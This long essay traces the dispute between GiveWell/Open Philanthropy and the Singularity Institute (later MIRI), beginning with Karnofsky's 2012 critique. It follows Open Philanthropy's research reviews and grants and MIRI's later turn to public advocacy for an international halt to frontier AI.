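Muehlhauser also doubted that a donor-advised fund was a safe place to leave money for the cause, because the charity that administers the fund need not follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity all offered such funds and were unlikely to overrule a donor who chose SI. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed.

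### How impressive SI had to be

In his answer to the July reply, Karnofsky acknowledged that many of his criticisms were weaker if SI's mission was broad. He said its mission might be to build a Friendly AGI, to develop a theory of Friendliness that other builders could use, or to reduce the risks from AGI in whatever way looked best. Having produced little theory is a serious fault if SI's job is to produce it, but if its job is to reduce risk by any means, SI can reply that recruiting supporters was more urgent.

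Karnofsky argued that this defense raises the standard SI has to meet. An organization with one narrow task can identify its competitors, promise particular results by a certain time and be held accountable for them. Donors have much less to check when an organization might do almost anything, so they need to be highly confident in its people. As evidence about SI's people, Muehlhauser had mainly offered the Sequences, the novel and the Summit. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

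Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what achievements would be enough, and how likely it was that an organization with such achievements would appear in the next five or ten years if SI's donors put their money into donor-advised funds. Muehlhauser said he was curious too. It was a good question, because Karnofsky's advice to wait is much less attractive if no better organization ever appears.

They also disagreed about which organizations SI had to outperform. Muehlhauser compared SI with FHI, the only other group he thought was working as directly on AI risk, and argued that each could do things the other could not. FHI had the prestige of Oxford, while SI could hire people with unusual backgrounds and try unconventional projects. Karnofsky compared SI with every organization that asks for donations.

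From SI's point of view, Karnofsky's comparison assumes its conclusion by treating existential risk as one cause among many. Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom's estimate that the loss from an existential catastrophe would exceed the value of 10¹⁶ human lives, even if people never left Earth. For anyone who accepts this and believes that AI is the most important existential risk, the only question is which group reduces that risk best, and a very well-run charity for a lesser cause is not a serious rival. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he was appealing to people who would accept these premises on reflection.

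From Karnofsky's point of view, Muehlhauser's comparison begs the question, because Karnofsky did not accept that existential risk should dominate all other concerns. He also objected that Muehlhauser had discussed how much good it would do to deal with AI risk well, but not how likely a donor was to help achieve that. The better of two groups working on a problem can still accomplish nothing. One commenter added that the narrow comparison leaves out the option of not working on AI risk yet. The first organizations to work on a problem may well appear before anyone can make useful progress, and someone who donated to work on AI risk in 1912 would probably have wasted the money.

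Karnofsky's objection about the donor's chance of helping applies even to people who share all of SI's values. In the comments, a reader called Mass_Driver illustrated it with heart attacks. Suppose a charity treats a group of elderly people, 10% of whom would normally have a heart attack within ten years. If only 5% do, the treatment is probably working, and if 12% do, the charity should try something else. But if SI spent $5 million over ten years and announced that it had cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%, nobody could check the claim. Mass_Driver gave instead to charities that relieve suffering people can see, or that guard against many disasters at once, such as a seed bank.

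Yudkowsky warned against the related mistake of demanding extraordinary evidence for a claim merely because much depends on it. Global warming has enormous consequences, but standard physics predicts it, so nobody should call it improbable. TheOtherDave replied that he doubted SI for a different reason. Most charities are not the best at what they do, so any charity's claim to be the best is initially improbable.

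### How readers reacted

Karnofsky's post soon became the most upvoted in LessWrong's history, though the people who upvoted it did not necessarily agree with its conclusion. Yudkowsky had helped make the site famous, and its readers included many of SI's donors. One SI supporter said that he would still encourage people to donate, but that SI would be lucky to get a critique this good twice a decade.

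Some of the most pointed criticism came from people who took AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky's first response had implied that SI had met only two critics worth taking seriously, one of them Karnofsky. Beckstead thought this was the mistake Karnofsky had described. He argued that if SI attracted few good critics, it should conclude that it needed to present its arguments better, not that something was wrong with everyone else. Muehlhauser said he very much agreed. Another reader thought SI had a more than 90% chance of becoming irrelevant, but considered that a very weak objection to an existential-risk charity. Still, the same reader thought the Center for Applied Rationality, the training group that SI was spinning off, had a better claim to donations.

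The July reply drew less argument than Muehlhauser had expected. Two readers donated $3,000 and $1,100 in response. Kaj Sotala showed it to a chat channel full of skeptics, who received it less warmly. One of them summed up most of its arguments as "yes we are bad but we will improve". Another commenter said such arguments persuade few people because they sound like the promises of someone caught cheating, and that SI would do better once it could say it had gone five years without a similar problem.

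Muehlhauser wondered whether long explanations helped SI. He reasoned that most donors already liked SI, and that the more it wrote, the more they would find to disagree with. One supporter said that a single bad argument in Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI had lowered their opinion of the whole organization. Others said they had wanted more explanations like the July reply and had been annoyed by the lack of them.

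Karnofsky's advice also appealed to people who had never given to SI. In the LessWrong discussion *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice*, one reader whose last donation had gone to a malaria charity recommended by GiveWell wrote that the benefit of giving to SI seemed highly uncertain, and that SI's current work would probably matter little compared with later work.

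## Where the two sides differ, and what the later record shows

When SI became MIRI in 2013, it also made technical research its main work. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained the change at a meeting that October. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, kept telling one another that MIRI had a bad strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser said that nobody else was going to make the technical progress, that research attracted stronger thinkers and more academic interest than essays on strategy did, and that other groups had taken over community-building and rationality training. Yudkowsky said that civilization wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and Amodei doubted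 that an AI with learned components that nobody fully understood would necessarily be dangerous.

The new focus met Karnofsky's complaint about how the staff spent their time, and it produced papers that outsiders could judge.

### Could outsiders judge the research?

In emails from early 2014, published as a dialogue by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, Muehlhauser conceded that MIRI failed most of the quick tests a busy outsider would apply. Accomplished academics did not seem to agree with it, its researchers lacked the normal credentials, and it seldom submitted its arguments to peer review. He thought MIRI could and had to fix this. Yudkowsky, by his account, would rather continue the research and hope that enough people understood it to fund it. Karnofsky sided mostly with Muehlhauser, but saw winning over outsiders as a way to learn from them as well as publicity. He added that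 someone could read all of the Sequences and still reasonably decline to fund MIRI. In his view, a donor first had to know MIRI's staff well or seek out the best criticisms from people who knew AI.

Two years later his own organization tried to do both. Open Philanthropy, the former GiveWell Labs, asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Four concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. The fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah) reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers assigned to each, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate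 student. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem-proving system, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. By Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers thought the five items together were what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. They also generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda was crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived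 within 20 years through deep learning.

The graduate-student comparison is harsh, but it covers only a sample of MIRI's work, tilted towards recent hires. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the bad reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research. But donors would then have hardly any way to tell good work from bad, which was Karnofsky's complaint in 2012. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge the research than the methods it was already using.

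MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. It defended two of the papers by saying they had led directly to a more important result, logical induction. Logical induction was the only one of the five items that no outside reviewer had seen, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Dewey and Christiano had heard it presented.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite its reservations. It was unsure of its assessment, and it thought MIRI would add to the number and variety of people working on AI safety. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's earlier contributions and the time its staff had spent on the review. Full support would have been about $1.5 million a year for two years.

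In October 2017 Open Philanthropy followed with $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical.

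The 2017 review weakens MIRI's prediction, since it shows that an eminent outsider could be impressed. It also shows that the 2016 exercise missed what was probably MIRI's best recent work. Recognition, or the lack of it, is much more useful evidence when a qualified person has examined the research.

The 2012 and 2016 judgments were not independent of each other. The 2016 assessment mainly expressed the opinions of Karnofsky, Dewey and Nick Beckstead. Amodei had joined the call with Tallinn, reviewed a draft of the 2012 post and, with Steinhardt, criticized MIRI's strategy in 2013. Christiano, the most optimistic of the advisers, had collaborated with MIRI, which is partly why Open Philanthropy left out older papers. The outside reviewers' assessments are better evidence, but the reviewers' independence is hard to check because they were anonymous.

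### Was outreach a distraction?

Karnofsky's description of how SI spent its time was accurate. In a later account of its history, MIRI said its primary focus from about 2006 to 2012 was building communities concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving. The two sides disagree about what this achieved.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave SI, by then renamed MIRI, considerable credit. MIRI had written in depth about value alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values, as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this alone deserved some money. MIRI had also inspired or helped a number of researchers whose work seemed useful. On this view, SI's outreach accomplished more than the research that replaced it.

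But in the same review, Open Philanthropy said it believed MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of talking about value alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. The review also mentioned unprofessional behavior by staff. Nobody has measured how many researchers MIRI attracted and how many it put off, so the net effect is a matter of judgment.

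The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supports both sides. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it conveyed a message very similar to MIRI's, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. So SI had been promoting ideas that serious people would accept, but it had presented them badly, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012. MIRI also can't take all the credit for the book. Muehlhauser acknowledged in the 2014 emails that Bostrom had been thinking about an intelligence explosion before MIRI existed, and that so had Chalmers, whom Muehlhauser had earlier named as one of the Singularity Summit's successes.

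Karnofsky may have been the most consequential person MIRI persuaded about AI risk. Open Philanthropy wrote that years of informal conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which became one of its main causes.

There is much less evidence on rationality training. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI credit for its early support of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and made grants to CFAR, but its review of MIRI did not report any measured effect of CFAR's workshops. Karnofsky's request for a test still stands, because the grants show only that Open Philanthropy thought the training was promising, not that it improved anyone's reasoning.

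### What Karnofsky took back

Karnofsky announced a change of mind in September 2016. *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016) summarizes it, and a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons.

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that an important subject must have experts, and that if none of them endorsed SI, they probably had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in SI's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. Few had concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. The response to Bostrom's book and reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist. He came to believe that no field contained the relevant experts,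 and knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky had also come close to thinking that feedback loops were necessary for doing good. He retreated from this view after reading about the history of philanthropy and science, because he kept finding people who had achieved a lot mainly by reasoning. Bell Labs, for instance, had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He still considered feedback very powerful, and thought that many people worried about AI risk gave it too little weight.

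A third change bears on the argument over whether rational people should be visibly successful. Karnofsky had once tried to become more like people with strong objective accomplishments. By 2016 he thought such people were often too busy to think carefully about unfamiliar questions, and that their good mental habits could not make up for this. This view is much closer to Muehlhauser's position that success is a poor test of rationality, at least on subjects far from the work that made someone successful.

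Karnofsky did not withdraw his criticisms of how SI was run. He wrote that MIRI had improved its operations since 2012 and dealt with some of his complaints, particularly about its lack of focus. He also did not accept that concern for future generations obliges every donor to fund work on existential risk. In the 2014 emails, Yudkowsky had objected that the best charity for saving lives today was very unlikely to be the best for the far future too. Karnofsky answered that he was claiming only that people should give where they understand what they are doing. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week doing whatever would help Africa most, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend it working as a dentist. Yudkowsky found this narrower claim far more reasonable, though not necessarily true.

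### Did withholding money help?

Donors as a whole did not follow Karnofsky's advice to stop giving. SI took in $500,000 to $700,000 in the year before the 2011 interview. By 2015, MIRI had income of $1.6 million and expenses of $1.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy. One fundraiser that summer raised $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares 2015), almost exactly what SI had received in all of 2009. By then, Nate Soares had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director.

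MIRI's research grew along with its income, so these years don't show an organization improving because it lost funding. They don't refute Karnofsky either, since MIRI might have improved faster with less money. The effect of his post is just as hard to isolate, because Muehlhauser had begun the reforms months before it appeared and they might have continued without it. MIRI did say in 2016 that its conversations with GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had helped it refine its views and arguments.

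In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any grant from zero to $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000 as the best signal of its attitude. It said that to renew the grant after two years, it would probably need a stronger case for the existing research, impressive results from a new machine learning program, or some other benefit. The favorable review of logical induction came well before the two years were up.

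After that, the conditions are harder to identify. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 it added $7,703,750, which brought its general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy mentions no results from the machine learning program in either its 2017 or its 2019 explanation.

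MIRI then cut back the research this money had largely supported. According to MIRI (2024), it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and scaled down its ambitions for alignment research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the problem in time. Its yearly expenses fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI now expects superintelligence to come from something like current techniques, and perhaps soon, which is close to the situation in which the 2016 advisers thought its agenda least likely to help. The advisers look to have been right about the agenda's usefulness, though MIRI's change of strategy is not an admission that the research was poor.

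### From research to public warning

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become the organization's top priority. MIRI had grown relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. A follow-up by MIRI (2024) said the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

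The largest product of the new strategy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. It reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI (2025) described journalists' reactions as often polarized. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI (2026) reported that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. MIRI also has a team that studies how countries could enforce a halt, for example by tracking AI chips, and it still supports a small amount of alignment research.

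MIRI is again spending heavily on outreach. Its projected 2026 budget was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance. Karnofsky's objection that outreach kept SI from its main task no longer applies, because outreach is now its main task. His question about feedback still does. Sales and audience figures show that people are paying attention, but not whether MIRI is any closer to its goal of an international halt. MIRI said that members of Congress had told it the book influenced them, but that it was too early to assess the effect with confidence. It also planned to hire someone to measure which arguments and methods worked, which is the kind of check Karnofsky had asked for.

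Some prospective donors wanted more than this. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one commenter wrote that other organizations had to explain what their money achieved, and asked for concrete reasons to prefer MIRI. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that outsiders can hardly judge its future projects by its past ones. That is reasonable for an organization that has just changed direction, but MIRI has done so several times, and each time its old record becomes less useful to donors.

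MIRI has enough money. Its 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, had a target of $6 million and raised $3.4 million from about 350 donors and a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together, these sums are about twice the projected budget for 2026, and MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled.

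### Who endorses what

Many eminent people now agree with SI's basic warning. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's own introduction to the subject, points out that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano, one of the 2016 advisers, predicted that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. A person can agree with these warnings without thinking that MIRI's theory of the problem is right or that MIRI spends money well.

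Fewer people have endorsed MIRI's arguments. Bengio, the geneticist George Church, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and former White House national security officials recommended the book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. This is far more support than SI could show in 2012, though recommending a book does not mean accepting its conclusion. Even people who worry about extinction can disagree widely about how likely it is. Hinton has said he would advise governments to assume a 10% chance within 20 years, though he has also put the risk above 50%, while MIRI calls extinction the expected outcome. News coverage is even weaker evidence of agreement. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), a profile in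 *Fortune*, focused on Soares's decision to stop saving for retirement because he thought humanity probably had less than ten years left.

Governments have begun to ask for MIRI's advice. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, submitted a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI in November 2023, and two years later a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited him to testify. An invitation shows that officials think MIRI is worth hearing. A large donation is a stronger endorsement, because the donor could have funded someone else, but MIRI's largest known backers are not new to its cause. Moskovitz's fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Tallinn, who vouched for SI in 2011, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The 195 first-time donors to the 2025 fundraiser, who gave 38% of the $1.8 million that came from individuals, are a better sign of new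 support.
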